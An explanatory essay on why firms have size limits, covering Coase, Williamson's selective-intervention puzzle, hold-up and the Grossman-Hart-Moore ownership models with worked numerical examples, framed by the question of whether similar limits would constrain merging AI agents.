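# Why there is no single giant firm, and whether the same limits would stop AI agents from merging

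## Why firms exist and why there is more than one

A firm is an organisation in which people produce things under the direction of an owner, or of managers who answer to the owner. Firms also buy from and sell to one another on markets, where prices rather than orders guide what each side does. Most products pass through both arrangements before they reach a customer. *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle* (Crémer, 2010) gives the example of a restaurant that can peel its own carrots or buy them already peeled. The difference is whether the restaurant's owner has authority over the person who peels them. Economists call it *integration* when one owner has authority over two activities, and *separation* when the activities belong to different owners. Every firm integrates some activities, but no firm makes everything it uses.

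The theory of the firm is the part of economics that explains where a firm's boundaries lie. It also has to explain why, if bringing activities under one owner saves trouble, one firm has not absorbed all the others. This question now also matters for AI agents, which are software systems that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own. Agents can work side by side in one company, and they might also combine in ways that people cannot. Whether such a combination could grow without limit depends partly on what limits the growth of firms.

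### Coase's question and his answer

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why prices determine where resources go in a market while a manager decides within a factory. Economists assumed that if labour earns more in one industry than in another, workers move until the difference disappears. Yet they also assumed that a workman moves between departments of a factory because he is ordered to. Production could in principle go on without managers. In the Lancashire cotton industry, for example, a weaver could rent power and floor space and get looms and yarn on credit.

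Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices, and buyer and seller have to negotiate a contract for each exchange. A long contract avoids some of this repeated bargaining, but the further ahead it reaches, the harder it is for the buyer to say what he will want. So the parties write the contract in general terms and let the buyer decide the details later. Employment is a contract of this kind, in which the employee agrees to obey the employer within certain limits in return for a wage. It replaces the separate contracts the employee would otherwise have to make with everyone he works alongside. Coase also noticed that a sales tax makes firms larger because it falls on trade between firms but not on the same transfer inside one firm, though he doubted that taxes had brought firms into existence.

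He called the costs of using the market "marketing costs". Economists now call them *transaction costs*, the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, and writing and enforcing the contract. They are separate from the cost of producing the good or service.

Authority inside a firm saves transaction costs but adds other costs. Let *m* be the cost of leaving a transaction to the market and *c* the cost of organising it inside the firm. An owner gains from taking a transaction inside as long as *c* is below *m*. If *c* rises as the firm takes in more transactions, the firm grows until the next one would cost as much inside as outside. (The outside option may also be another firm that could organise the transaction more cheaply.) If *c* stayed below *m* at every size, the firm would grow until nothing remained outside it. Coase raised this problem when he asked, "Why is not all production carried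 on by one big firm?"

Many transactions are cheaper on the market, but one firm could still run everything else. For there to be many firms, the cost of organising work inside a firm has to rise with the amount that one organiser handles. This rise also explains why two neighbouring firms keep trading even when either could arrange the trade internally for less than the market costs them. To bring its purchases from firm B in-house, firm A would have to take over all of B's other work too, and it may do that work so much worse than B that the loss exceeds the saving.

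### Why the cost inside rises

Coase wrote little more than a paragraph on why costs rise as a firm grows. Organising an extra transaction may cost more in a larger firm. The entrepreneur, who has more to manage, may fail to put labour and materials to their best use. A large firm may also have to pay more for some of what it needs, such as able managers, because many people would rather head a small business than a department of a big one. Coase expected costs and mistakes to grow faster when a firm's activities were far apart, differed in kind or faced frequent price changes. The telephone, which lowers the cost of organising over distance, would therefore make firms larger unless it lowered the cost of using the market by more. He admitted that the discussion was brief and incomplete.

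Coase's remarks describe a rising cost without really explaining it. An entrepreneur who makes more mistakes as the firm grows could hire a second manager as able as himself and hand over half the work. Coase does not say why the two halves should then do worse than two separate firms. Crémer's complaint that Coase gave "very little guidance" on how to evaluate either side of the balance seems fair.

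In a 1933 preface that Coase quotes, the American economist Frank Knight wrote that the hope of monopoly profit gives firms a powerful reason for "continuous and unlimited expansion". He reasoned that some equally powerful force must make large firms less efficient, or competition could not exist. Knight doubted that general principles governed this force and put much of it down to personality and historical accident. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, he had already complained that economists often mentioned diminishing returns to management but hardly ever studied them, a complaint Canback repeats in *Limits of Firm Size*.

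During the industrial troubles of the 1920s, many people in Britain wanted to merge cotton mills and other struggling businesses into larger units, which they called "rationalisation". Cristiano (2015), in *Theories of the firm in England before Coase*, describes a group of economists who resisted the idea that bigger firms are always more efficient. One of them, Austin Robinson of Cambridge, argued in 1931 that technical efficiency had no upper limit but management did, so a firm could become too large to run well. Philip Sargant Florence, a professor of commerce at Birmingham, disagreed. He pointed out that a management is an organisation, not a single person, and he saw no limit to the gains from specialising people and equipment on a larger and larger scale. The two men argued over it in the *Economic Journal* in 1934 but settled little.

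They disagreed about whether human mental capacity sets the limit. Arnold Plant, who had taught Coase at the London School of Economics, sided with Robinson and wrote of how hard it is to draw an ever greater response from the "(still only human) organism" at the centre of a business. If that were the only constraint, a more capable organism would raise the limit, and a sufficiently capable one might remove it. Coase had taken this approach himself in 1932. According to Cristiano, he gave it up because, as he later recalled, it "was going nowhere". In 1937 he nevertheless included diminishing returns to management among his reasons why firms stop growing.

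### Specific investment and hold-up

For decades few economists took up the 1937 article, and those who eventually did made progress mostly on the cost of using the market. One obstacle, Williamson (2009) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, was that people could use transaction costs to explain any arrangement after the fact. A useful theory had to predict which exchanges are costly to arrange on a market and which are cheap.

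The prediction that emerged in the 1970s starts from gaps in contracts. An *incomplete contract* does not specify what happens in every situation, and Williamson argues that all complex contracts are incomplete because the people who write them have limited powers of reasoning. The gaps do little harm while either side can switch to another partner on similar terms. They matter once one side has made a *specific investment*, which is spending or effort worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. The other side can then exploit the investment to force better terms for itself, which economists call *hold-up*.

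Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printer who installs a press for a publisher at an agreed $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and its purchase price, spread over its life, comes to $4,000 a day, so the printer just breaks even. Once the press is installed, the best offer from another publisher is $3,500. The first publisher can claim hard times and cut the payment to a little over $3,500, saving nearly $2,000 a day, and the printer will still do better to accept than to switch. Without a second publisher nearby, the printer could lose up to $3,000 a day, since the press would earn only $1,000 a day elsewhere. The printer can also put pressure on the publisher. A newspaper cannot wait, so a threat to remove the press may work even if it is plainly illegal.

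The risk that a publisher or its printer will exploit the other's dependence can waste resources as well as shift money between them. The publisher may pay for standby facilities it would not otherwise need, and a printer who foresees the danger will buy less specialised equipment. Common ownership of press and newspaper removes this conflict. Klein and colleagues observe that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can plan ahead and use a printer anywhere in the United States, generally do not. They offer such cases as suggestive evidence and call for more systematic work.

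Another of their examples comes from the oil industry, and Crémer uses a version of it in his classes. In the example, a pipeline joins a desert oil well to a refinery, and the well, pipeline and refinery are useful only to each other. A separate owner of the pipeline could pay the well's owner as little as the cost of extracting the oil, and charge the refinery as much as oil from its next-best source would cost. Well owners and refiners who foresee this have good reason to own the pipeline themselves. Klein and colleagues report that they commonly do so through a joint company, in which each owner's share roughly matches the amount of oil it sends through the pipeline.

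If the well is instead on the coast, ships can carry the oil. The well's owner can hire another ship if one shipowner asks too much, and the shipowner can serve other wells. Neither depends on the other, so separate firms can own the well, the ships and the refinery. Crémer says that 90 per cent of his graduate students see the difference at once. David Friedman argues more generally in *Postscript to Coase* that the more buyers and sellers there are for a good, the less room any of them has to hold out for a better price, and the cheaper it becomes to use the market.

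A long-term contract or the threat of taking future business elsewhere could in principle protect the owner of the desert well. Both become more expensive as the amount at risk from hold-up grows, so integration should be more likely where investments are highly specific.

### The missing half of the explanation

This explains why integration helps in the desert, but not why the coastal well should stay separate. Hold-up is no great danger there, so integration would bring little benefit. But unless integration also did some harm, even a trivial saving, such as a shared car park, would be reason enough for one company to buy the ships, and then everything else.

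Klein and colleagues assume that running a broader firm has a cost, and that this cost does not vary systematically with how specific the investments are. The assumption lets them predict where integration is more likely, but it leaves the cost as unexplained as Coase had left it. Grossman and Oliver Hart set out to explain it in 1986, and noted that the earlier work had emphasised the benefits of control.

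One obvious possible source of the harm is the difficulty of getting other people to do what one wants. Economists call the party who wants something done the *principal* and the party who does it the *agent*. An owner is a principal, and a hired manager is an agent who may know things the owner does not and may prefer an easier life. Agents are harder to monitor in some trades than in others. Friedman notes that an employer can pay fruit pickers by the weight of the fruit but has trouble telling how hard a lawyer or a teacher works, so he expects law firms and schools to be smaller.

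That explains differences between trades, but not why a merger would make anything worse. An independent supplier is an agent too. In the standard theory, the principal offers a contract and then takes no further part while the agent acts, so an owner who buys a supplier can offer its manager the same contract as before. Crémer infers that integration could then never do worse than separation. This difficulty is known as the puzzle of selective intervention. *Headquarters*, the central authority of the integrated firm, could apparently leave each *division*, a unit that might have been a firm of its own, alone except when stepping in raises their joint gains.

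### Three ways of combining AI agents

The word "agent" can be confusing here because an AI agent may be an agent in the economist's sense, a principal that instructs other AI agents, or both. AI agents can combine in three ways, which differ in what happens to their goals.

A company can run *separate AI agents under one owner*, where each agent has its own task and may pursue its own goal, and the owner has authority over all of them, much as headquarters has over its divisions. A company can also run *copies that share one goal*, which are many instances of the same system, each perhaps with different information. *Merging* replaces several AI agents that have different goals with one decision-maker that pursues a combined goal, such as a weighted sum of the original goals. Firms have no close counterpart to this, because the people in them keep their own aims when the firms merge.

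## Williamson's argument that headquarters cannot leave its divisions alone

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Williamson described the puzzle of selective intervention and proposed an answer. Under selective intervention, a firm buys one of its suppliers, tells both units to carry on as before, and steps in only when a change would raise their joint gains, for instance by having the supplier delay one order to rush another.

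Let *S* be the joint surplus of the two units when they act as separate firms, and *I* the surplus when headquarters steps in. Both vary with circumstances. A headquarters that always picks the better course gets the larger of *S* and *I*, which is never less than *S*. The same reasoning applies to competitors and to unrelated businesses. Williamson answers that a merger changes *S*, because the units behave differently afterward, whatever headquarters tells them.

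He used the puzzle to reject several older explanations. Knight had argued that uncertainty limits how large a business one person can manage. But joining two firms does not add to the uncertainty they face, and headquarters can leave each decision with the people who made it before. Economies of scale do not settle the matter either, since a supplier that serves many customers can go on serving them under a new owner. (Williamson concedes that the buyer's competitors may not want to order from a supplier it owns.)

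He also rejected an explanation of his own from 1967, which rested on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments with messages passing from person to person. In one, eighteen people in turn copied the previous person's drawing of an owl, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Williamson had reasoned that a larger firm needs more layers of managers, and that reports and orders get distorted in the same way as they pass through those layers. That would limit a firm that ran everything from the top, but it does not explain why a headquarters that left its divisions alone would do worse than separate firms.

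### What changes when an owner becomes a manager

Williamson starts with a supplier run by its owner. The buyer pays him for the assets and keeps him on as manager of the new division. They agree on a formula for the *transfer price*, the price at which one division sells to another. The manager keeps the division's revenue minus its costs and a charge for using the machines. This gives him *high-powered incentives*, meaning his income rises nearly one for one with the value he creates. In return, he must adapt when the buyer tells him to, and the buyer can dismiss him if he refuses.

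Williamson assumes that the specific investment is in machinery and not in the manager's skills. If only the manager knew how to do the work, buying the machines would give the buyer no real power over him, and the two would go on bargaining as before.

The manager now runs machines that belong to someone else. Suppose a $10,000 overhaul this year would save $30,000 in repairs after he has left. An owner would pay for the overhaul, but a manager who keeps this year's net revenue has reason to skip it and run the machines hard. Headquarters can set maintenance rules and check that he follows them, but checking costs money that nobody had to spend when the owner ran the machines himself. Concern for his reputation may restrain the manager, though not always.

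Headquarters can also cheat the manager. It can lower the transfer price or raise the costs it charges to his division. An independent supplier is protected by the threat that he will take his machines elsewhere, but the manager owns no machines. Even a guarantee of employment helps him little if headquarters can move him to another post. He could in principle go to court, but Williamson considers the courts a costly and unreliable way to police a firm's internal prices and accounts. A seller who foresees this will put little trust in promises of future income and will demand as much as he can get when he sells.

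*Inside contracting*, a system that New England manufacturers tried around 1900, had some of these faults. The company provided floor space, machinery and materials, and a contractor hired his own workers and made the product for a negotiated price per piece. Contractors neglected the equipment. They also put off improving the production process until they had renewed their contracts, presumably because the company would otherwise have offered a lower price. When the owners thought a contractor had earned too much, they tried to recover some of it at the next renewal.

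Firms can avoid much of this by paying the manager a salary and checking his work occasionally. He then gains little by running down the machines and loses little when headquarters alters the accounts. But a salary is a *low-powered incentive*, meaning that it barely rises with the value he creates, so he has less reason to work hard. He will, however, adapt to new instructions without bargaining over each one. That matters a good deal when the investments are specific, as with the desert oil well and its pipeline. When the buyer can easily switch to another supplier, as with the ships that serve the coastal well, the market already allows the firms to adapt well, so a merger weakens incentives without a compensating benefit.

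### New ideas and the rewards for them

Williamson thinks the damage is worst where innovation matters. Suppose the buying division proposes an improvement and the supplying division pays to develop it. An independent supplier would keep the profit and could refuse a buyer who asked for a share. Inside one firm, the buying division can appeal to headquarters, which can grant the request. Large differences in pay between the two divisions would also cause resentment. The supplying division's managers expect to have to share, so they put less into the next improvement.

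Headquarters can face this problem even if it intends to honour the agreement in full. Managers cannot easily verify that the accounts are honest, and headquarters cannot easily prove it, so suspicion alone is enough to weaken the managers' effort.

Williamson takes an example from the economist Branko Horvat, who described a computer centre in a socialist enterprise that could not cover its costs. The enterprise's council promised the staff a share of any improvement over previous years, and an unusually able new manager then achieved a very large improvement. The council declared that the scheme did not apply, arguing that nobody had expected such a result and that the staff should not earn more than others, and distributed the surplus as it saw fit. The centre went back to making losses. The enterprise was socialist, so private greed cannot be the whole reason organisations break such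 promises. Another of Williamson's examples is the conglomerate Tenneco, which lost many of an acquired oil company's specialists within a year. He calls his examples "merely suggestive".

### How much a broken promise costs

A small model lets us calculate the loss. Suppose a manager who puts in effort *e* produces something worth *e*, and the effort costs him *e*²/2, so each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. If he owns the business and keeps everything he produces, he maximizes *e* − *e*²/2 by choosing *e* = 1, which yields a surplus of 0.5.

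Now suppose the manager expects headquarters to take a share *t* of what he produces. He keeps (1 − *t*)*e* but still bears the whole cost of the effort, so he chooses *e* = 1 − *t*. The total surplus, including headquarters' share, is (1 − *t*) − (1 − *t*)²/2 = (1 − *t*²)/2, which is *t*²/2 less than an owner would produce.

| Share the manager expects to lose | Effort he chooses | Joint surplus | Loss |
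|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the manager expects to lose half of what he produces, integration is worthwhile only if its other gains exceed 0.125. These could come from avoiding hold-up, better coordination or shared facilities. But shared facilities no longer justify every merger. A shared car park that saves 0.01 justifies one only if the manager expects to lose less than about 14 per cent.

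The loss depends on what the manager expects, so headquarters suffers it even when it intends to take nothing, unless he believes that. He has good reason to doubt it. Before he starts, headquarters would like to promise him the whole result of his work and recover its share through a lower salary or a lower price for his firm. Once he has done the work, headquarters gains by taking some of the result, whatever it promised. If nothing held it back, it would take everything, and a manager who foresaw this would do no work. The share *t* therefore measures how much headquarters can get away with taking, given its reputation and the manager's ability to detect changes in the accounts.

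A seller who foresees the loss may get a higher price for his firm, which changes who bears the loss but does not restore the effort. The model leaves out the neglect of machines and assumes that *t* is the same however large the firm becomes. It gives a reason why some mergers are unprofitable, but predicting which ones would require an account of how *t* varies.

### Firms that salaried managers already run

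Most large companies do not belong to the people who run them. If the supplier's manager worked for a salary before the merger, he has no ownership to lose, so the puzzle remains. Williamson asks why one firm does not buy up all the companies whose shares are spread among many investors.

Williamson answers that even salaried managers are worse off after a merger in ways that affect their work. Their salaries usually follow their unit's reported results after a delay, and the buying division may now influence how those results are reported. An independent supplier also has reason to promote people who bargain hard with its customers. After a merger those customers are colleagues, and people who get on with them are more likely to be promoted. Outside investors also see the whole firm's results more clearly than those of one division, so a weak division can escape their notice for longer.

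Williamson also expects three bureaucratic habits to be stronger inside a firm than between firms. One is an urge to manage. Managers overestimate their ability to handle complicated problems, and some also use the firm's resources for their own aims. Headquarters may therefore step in when it should not, even if it sincerely meant to hold back. Williamson advises firms whose managers recognize this weakness to refuse mergers whose advocates can point only to small gains, and he compares this to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast.

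Headquarters also tends to forgive failure. A customer who is unhappy with a supplier's work can buy elsewhere. Inside a firm, a failing division can explain itself, and headquarters has the records to judge whether the explanation is fair. That helps when the division would be hard to replace. But employees expect the same fair hearing whatever kind of work they do, so the firm cannot limit its patience to the divisions where it is useful. Because employees know that excuses will count, they try less hard to avoid failing.

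Managers also do one another favours. They may approve a colleague's project in return for his support, or keep buying from an internal supplier that is no longer competitive. Each time a machine wears out, replacing it looks cheaper than closing the unit, and the managers whose jobs depend on the unit do not want to ask whether it should close. A unit that should have closed can therefore survive through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable.

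Williamson admits that his points about salaried managers are more speculative than those about owners, and that the effects are probably weaker. He offers little evidence of their size. Economists had studied the failures of markets far more than those of bureaucracies, and he expected the main limits to integration to prove bureaucratic. It is plausible that people inside firms are more forgiving, but this rests on an assumption about how colleagues treat each other and does not follow from ownership alone.

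### An owner who goes on acting

Crémer compared the solutions to the puzzle that economists had proposed by 2010. He found that in all of them the owner keeps acting after signing the contract and cannot commit himself to act as an outside customer would, whereas in the standard theory he withdraws. The contract must therefore give the owner, too, a reason to behave well.

Ownership can make the difference in two ways. In a 1990 model by Michael Riordan, it lets the buyer do things it could not do before. The buyer takes control of the supplier's accounts, learns more about the supplier's costs, and can falsify the supplier's results. Because the buyer gains from falsifying them whenever it owes the manager a bonus, it can never credibly promise one. In the 1986 model by Grossman and Hart, ownership instead changes what each side can demand when they bargain again after investing.

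Crémer argues that the problem would remain even if the owner cared about the manager as well as himself. In a model he published in 1995, good results depend on both the manager's ability and his effort. A customer who sees only the results cannot tell an able manager who had bad luck from a poor one, so an able manager works hard to avoid being mistaken for a poor one. An owner with inside information can see that the manager is able even when the results are bad. After a failure, the owner would gladly offer new terms and the manager would gladly accept them, since both gain at that point. But the manager knows in advance that this will happen, so he works less hard from the start.

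Crémer's argument resembles Williamson's point about forgiveness but does not assume any special kindness inside firms, only an owner who knows more than an outsider and cannot promise to ignore what he knows. Similar reasoning explains *influence costs*, the losses that arise when employees lobby those with authority. Headquarters might do better to ignore all lobbying, but once it has useful information, it will want to act on it.

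Crémer also points out that the puzzle can be reversed. If two firms would gain by merging, they could instead sign a contract in which each promises to act as it would after a merger. They would get the same gains, so no merger would ever be worthwhile. His answer is the same as before. The contract would not give the parties the same incentives as a merger, because they go on making decisions after they sign it.

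Williamson had already described how such a contract falls short. Two separate firms can agree that the buyer will pay the supplier's costs plus a margin, which is roughly how a division works. But an independent supplier has a reason to spend the buyer's money on equipment and training that will help it win other customers, since it keeps both when the contract ends. Its costs are also harder to audit. Employees of the same firm often help its auditors, because waste in one division threatens them all, whereas an independent supplier's staff protect their own firm's profits. Grossman and Hart disagreed, assuming that a buyer can carry out the same audits whether or not it owns the supplier.

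Williamson supports his view with the historian Alfred Chandler's account of American railroads in the late nineteenth century. The railroads tried to coordinate through alliances and then federations, but members misreported the weight of freight and the distance it travelled. Audits did not stop this, and the railroads eventually merged. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because no court would enforce these agreements to limit competition, and members might have kept a lawful contract better.

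### Impossible or only costly

Williamson writes that selective intervention is not feasible. *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?* (Foss, 2006) questions whether he has shown this. The neglect of machines and the manipulation of accounts explain why a merger weakens incentives, but they don't show that headquarters causes harm by stepping in when joint gains are available. Foss finds a more direct argument near the end of Williamson's chapter, which briefly lists promises that nobody can enforce without cost. Headquarters may promise to reward innovation in full or to leave promotion prospects unchanged, and stepping in can break such a promise.

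Foss concludes that "impossibility" is a roundabout name for organisational costs, which a firm has to weigh against the risk of hold-up on the market. This seems right. In the effort model, a merger costs *t*²/2, and the firm should merge if the other gains are larger. Williamson has ruled out only a merger that brings gains and no losses, which is enough to answer the original puzzle.

Foss also doubts that promises within firms are always less reliable than contracts between them. Williamson and his followers argue that headquarters can always take back the authority it lends a division's manager, while independent firms can rely on courts to enforce their contracts. This argument assumes that the courts work. Where they are slow or corrupt, a promise inside a firm may be safer than a contract between firms, and Foss expects more integration in such countries. Jung-Chin Shen, a reader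 who commented on the article, agreed and wrote that business groups in developing countries are often more profitable than specialised firms, though he gave no figures.

*Another Cost of Selective Intervention* (Klein 2006), by Peter Klein rather than the Klein of the printing-press example, adds that customers may also doubt a parent company's promises. The large brewer Molson Coors tries to hide that it makes Blue Moon, a beer that sells to people who like small breweries. McDonald's was once the majority owner of the restaurant chain Chipotle, and Klein thinks Chipotle's customers would have minded had they known. He infers that buyers do not believe a large company can leave a small one alone. But buyers may simply dislike large companies, which would harm sales even if headquarters never interfered.

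Foss later came to a more favourable view of headquarters. In *More on Selective Intervention*, a post in the newsletter Notes from a Strategy Scholar, he observes that his earlier research, including a study of the hearing-aid maker Oticon, had treated managers mainly as people whom others must keep from meddling. If that were all they did, it would be hard to explain why firms have a headquarters. He and three colleagues then surveyed 528 subunits of one European financial services company, spread across 13 countries and 48 corporate functions such as IT and human resources. Where the subunits of a function agreed that headquarters intervened often, they carried out its strategy better. Foss suggests that people may be unsure what rare intervention means, but learn what to expect when intervention is frequent and visible.

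The result challenges the assumption that less intervention is always better, but it does not test Williamson's argument directly. The survey covered one company and measured how well subunits carried out headquarters' plans. It did not measure whether they worked as hard or invented as much as independent firms would have, and a subunit can follow instructions more faithfully while having fewer ideas of its own.

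### Prices and information as limits

Economists also disagree about whether incentives explain the limits on firm size. In *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, a short post about Google's attempt to give some units more independence, Klein (2010) notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow emphasised the flow of information inside firms. Klein prefers an argument about prices that goes back to the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises.

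Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not plan production sensibly. If the state owned all the machines and materials, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no market prices. Planners could not tell which of the many ways to make a product used resources worth the least. Klein (1996), in *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization*, stresses that this problem would remain even if everyone worked as hard for the state as for themselves. Incentives help a principal get an agent to carry out a task, but the principal still needs a way to work out which tasks are worth doing.

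The American economist Murray Rothbard applied the argument to firms in 1962. A large firm usually judges its divisions by their profits and gives more money to the ones that do well. Suppose one division makes gearboxes and another puts them into cars. To work out what each division earns, the firm needs a price for gearboxes. If at least one other producer sells gearboxes, the firm can use the market price. If the firm becomes the only maker and user of gearboxes, it has to invent a price, and it can no longer tell whether making them is worth the money. A firm that owned everything would face this problem with every part and material it used.

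Klein considers this the upper limit that other theories lack, but it is a very distant one. A firm can buy a great many suppliers before it becomes the only producer of anything, so the argument cannot explain why the owner of a coastal oil well does not buy a few of the ships that serve it. Klein acknowledges that Rothbard's claim concerns only the maximum size, not the cost of each step towards it. He suggests testing the general idea by checking whether firms that use market prices internally do better in the long run than firms that set their own, but in 1996 he knew of little such research.

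Selective intervention also raises a difficulty for Rothbard's argument. Headquarters could tell the gearbox and car divisions to keep bargaining as if they were separate firms, and use the prices they reach. Klein notes that some firms do let their divisions bargain, but he thinks the resulting prices contain less information than market prices. Mises's explanation was that people cannot "play speculation and investment" without their own money at stake. If so, internal prices mislead largely because the managers who set them are not owners, and Rothbard's limit depends in part on the loss of incentives that Williamson described.

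Klein argues that faster calculation would not solve the problem, because the equations of a planned economy take as given what entrepreneurs have to find out, such as which products to try and which methods to abandon. He is replying to the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who claimed in 1965 that a computer could solve all of those equations in less than a second. *Economic Calculation and the Organization of Markets*, a later article in the *Review of Austrian Economics*, treats the two approaches as complements and argues that calculation would not be a problem in a world without transaction costs.

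Williamson's objection to his own theory of distorted messages also applies to Arrow's concern with information. A headquarters that cannot absorb everything its divisions know can leave that knowledge, and the decisions that depend on it, with the divisions. An explanation based on information therefore has to show why owning a division makes matters worse even when headquarters does this. In Crémer's 1995 model, the harm comes from headquarters knowing too much about its managers.

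## Models in which asset ownership decides who invests

A manager who expects headquarters to take a share of what he produces puts in less effort. Williamson did not explain how large that share can be, or why it should change when a firm gets a new owner. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, derived the answers to both questions from who owns the assets. According to the economist Schmitz, the leading modern explanation of why some transactions take place inside firms builds on their approach.

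Grossman and Hart define a firm by the assets it owns, such as machines, inventories and client lists, not by the people it employs. In the eighteenth century, many shoemakers who had sewn shoes at home moved into factories and used the owner's machines. Even if the owner paid them by the piece in both cases, Grossman and Hart consider the factory more integrated because the firm owns more of the assets the work requires.

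A contract can give one party specific rights over another's asset. A publisher, for example, can buy the right to have a printer produce a certain number of copies of a book. If the book sells better than expected and the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one. Economists call this right to decide whatever the contract leaves out a *residual control right*. Since it is impractical to list every right that might matter, a party can instead buy the asset, which gives the buyer all the unlisted rights at once and takes them away from the seller.

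### The order of moves

In the model, two firms deal with each other, and each has a manager who receives everything his firm earns. The managers first sign a contract, which settles only who owns which assets and what one pays the other. Each then makes a specific investment, such as learning the other's requirements. Each can see what the other has invested, but neither can prove it to a court. Once circumstances become clear, the managers bargain over how to use the assets.

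Grossman and Hart give the example of a power station built next to a coal mine. The coal may contain many impurities, and the contract cannot cover all of them. Suppose the problem turns out to be ash. If the power station owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig where the coal has less ash. If the mine owns the power station, it can have the boiler altered to burn the coal it already digs.

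Once the managers know that ash is the problem, they can easily write a contract about it. The model assumes that this bargaining costs nothing, so they always agree on the arrangement with the highest joint value, whoever owns the assets. Ownership affects only how they divide that value. Each side receives its *outside option*, meaning what it would get if the talks failed, plus half of the gain from agreeing. The managers have already invested by then, but they foresaw this division when they chose how much to invest.

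The model makes the strong assumption that the first contract cannot fix the investments, fix the later use of the assets, or transfer all of one firm's benefits to the other. If the contract could do any one of these, the managers could reach the best outcome under any ownership. Grossman and Hart concede that real firms can usually contract on something, such as the quantity of coal, but expect some version of their results to hold.

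### A supplier, a buyer and one plant

Suppose a supplier makes parts for a buyer in a single plant. The supplier's investment *i* adds 2*i* to their joint value and costs him *i*²/2. The buyer's investment *j* adds *j* and costs him *j*²/2. If their bargaining fails, whoever owns the plant keeps 60 per cent of the value of his own investment, and the other keeps nothing.

The joint surplus is 2*i* + *j* − *i*²/2 − *j*²/2. It is highest at *i* = 2 and *j* = 1, where it equals 2.5.

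If the supplier owns the plant, his outside option is 1.2*i* and the buyer's is zero. Agreement raises their total from 1.2*i* to 2*i* + *j*, a gain of 0.8*i* + *j*, which they split equally. After paying for their investments they receive:

- supplier: 1.2*i* + (0.8*i* + *j*)/2 − *i*²/2 = 1.6*i* + 0.5*j* − *i*²/2
- buyer: (0.8*i* + *j*)/2 − *j*²/2 = 0.4*i* + 0.5*j* − *j*²/2

Each side invests until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, so 1.6 − *i* = 0 for the supplier and 0.5 − *j* = 0 for the buyer.

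If the buyer owns the plant, his outside option is 0.6*j* and the supplier's is zero. The gain from agreement is now 2*i* + 0.4*j*, so they receive:

- supplier: (2*i* + 0.4*j*)/2 − *i*²/2 = *i* + 0.2*j* − *i*²/2
- buyer: 0.6*j* + (2*i* + 0.4*j*)/2 − *j*²/2 = *i* + 0.8*j* − *j*²/2

The conditions become 1 − *i* = 0 and 0.8 − *j* = 0.

| Who controls the plant | *i* | *j* | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
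| Best possible investments | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Supplier (separation) | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.295 |
| Buyer (integration) | 1 | 0.8 | 1.98 |
| Nobody may use it unless both agree | 1 | 0.5 | 1.875 |

The talks never fail, but half of each side's reward for investing depends on what it would get if they did. An extra unit of investment by the supplier would bring him 2 if he could keep its whole value. If he owns the plant, it would bring him 1.2 if the talks failed, so his reward is the average of the two, 1.6. If he doesn't own the plant, it would bring him nothing if the talks failed, and his reward falls to 1. In the terms of the effort model, the owner expects to lose a share *t* of 0.2 and the other side expects to lose 0.5.

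The buyer would not offer enough for the supplier to sell him the plant. Owning it would raise the buyer's net return from 0.765 to 1.32, so he would pay at most 0.555. The supplier's net return would fall from 1.53 to 0.66, so he would want at least 0.87.

The result depends on whose investment matters more. Suppose a unit of the buyer's investment adds *b* instead of 1. He then invests 0.5*b* if the supplier owns the plant (separation) and 0.8*b* if he owns it himself (integration). The joint surplus is 1.92 + 0.375*b*² under separation and 1.5 + 0.48*b*² under integration. The two are equal at *b* = 2, the value of a unit of the supplier's investment. At *b* = 3, integration yields 5.82 and separation 5.295, so he can buy the plant at a price the supplier will accept.

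Neither side invests too much in this example, because an owner keeps only part of the value if talks fail. Grossman and Hart allow for overinvestment. If talks failed, a power station that owned the mine could insist on the coal that best suited its boiler, whatever this cost the mine. An investment may therefore look more valuable to the owner in that situation than it is. Because that situation counts for half of the owner's reward, the owner may invest too much while the other side invests too little. Separate ownership is then better if both investments are fairly important, because it gives both sides moderate incentives.

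### Why a promise does not restore the incentive

Suppose the buyer buys the plant anyway and promises to bargain as if the supplier still owned it. If the supplier believed this, he would invest 1.6 and the buyer 0.5, as before. But when they bargained, the buyer would get 0.89 by keeping his promise and 2 by using his power as owner. The supplier can foresee this, so he invests 1 instead of 1.6.

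A court could enforce the buyer's promise to intervene selectively only if the promise stated what the buyer may do with the plant in each situation, and the parties could not describe those situations. Grossman and Hart therefore conclude that an owner cannot commit to selective intervention. The powers left out of the contract are the residual rights, and giving all of them back would amount to giving back the plant.

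Williamson's headquarters did harm by altering the accounts or by intervening when it should not. In this model, headquarters does neither and always agrees to the best use of the plant. The harm comes earlier, when the supplier invests less because it can no longer refuse. Keeping the firms separate has a similar drawback, since the buyer is then in the weaker position and invests less. Laboratory experiments have since tested whether people respond to ownership in this way.

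### More people and more assets

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the model to any number of people and assets, including employees who own nothing. They treat ownership as only the right to keep others from using an asset. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the others and the machines, whereas a customer of an independent supplier can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Workers who will need the machines later therefore have a reason to learn skills the owner finds useful.

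In their example, a chef and a skipper work on a yacht and serve a rich tycoon. The chef can learn, at a cost of 100, a style of cooking that would be worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else. The skipper is easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the consent of both the skipper and the tycoon, so he expects a third of the 240. That is 80, which is less than the cost, so he does not learn the style. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains with him alone, expects 120, and learns it.

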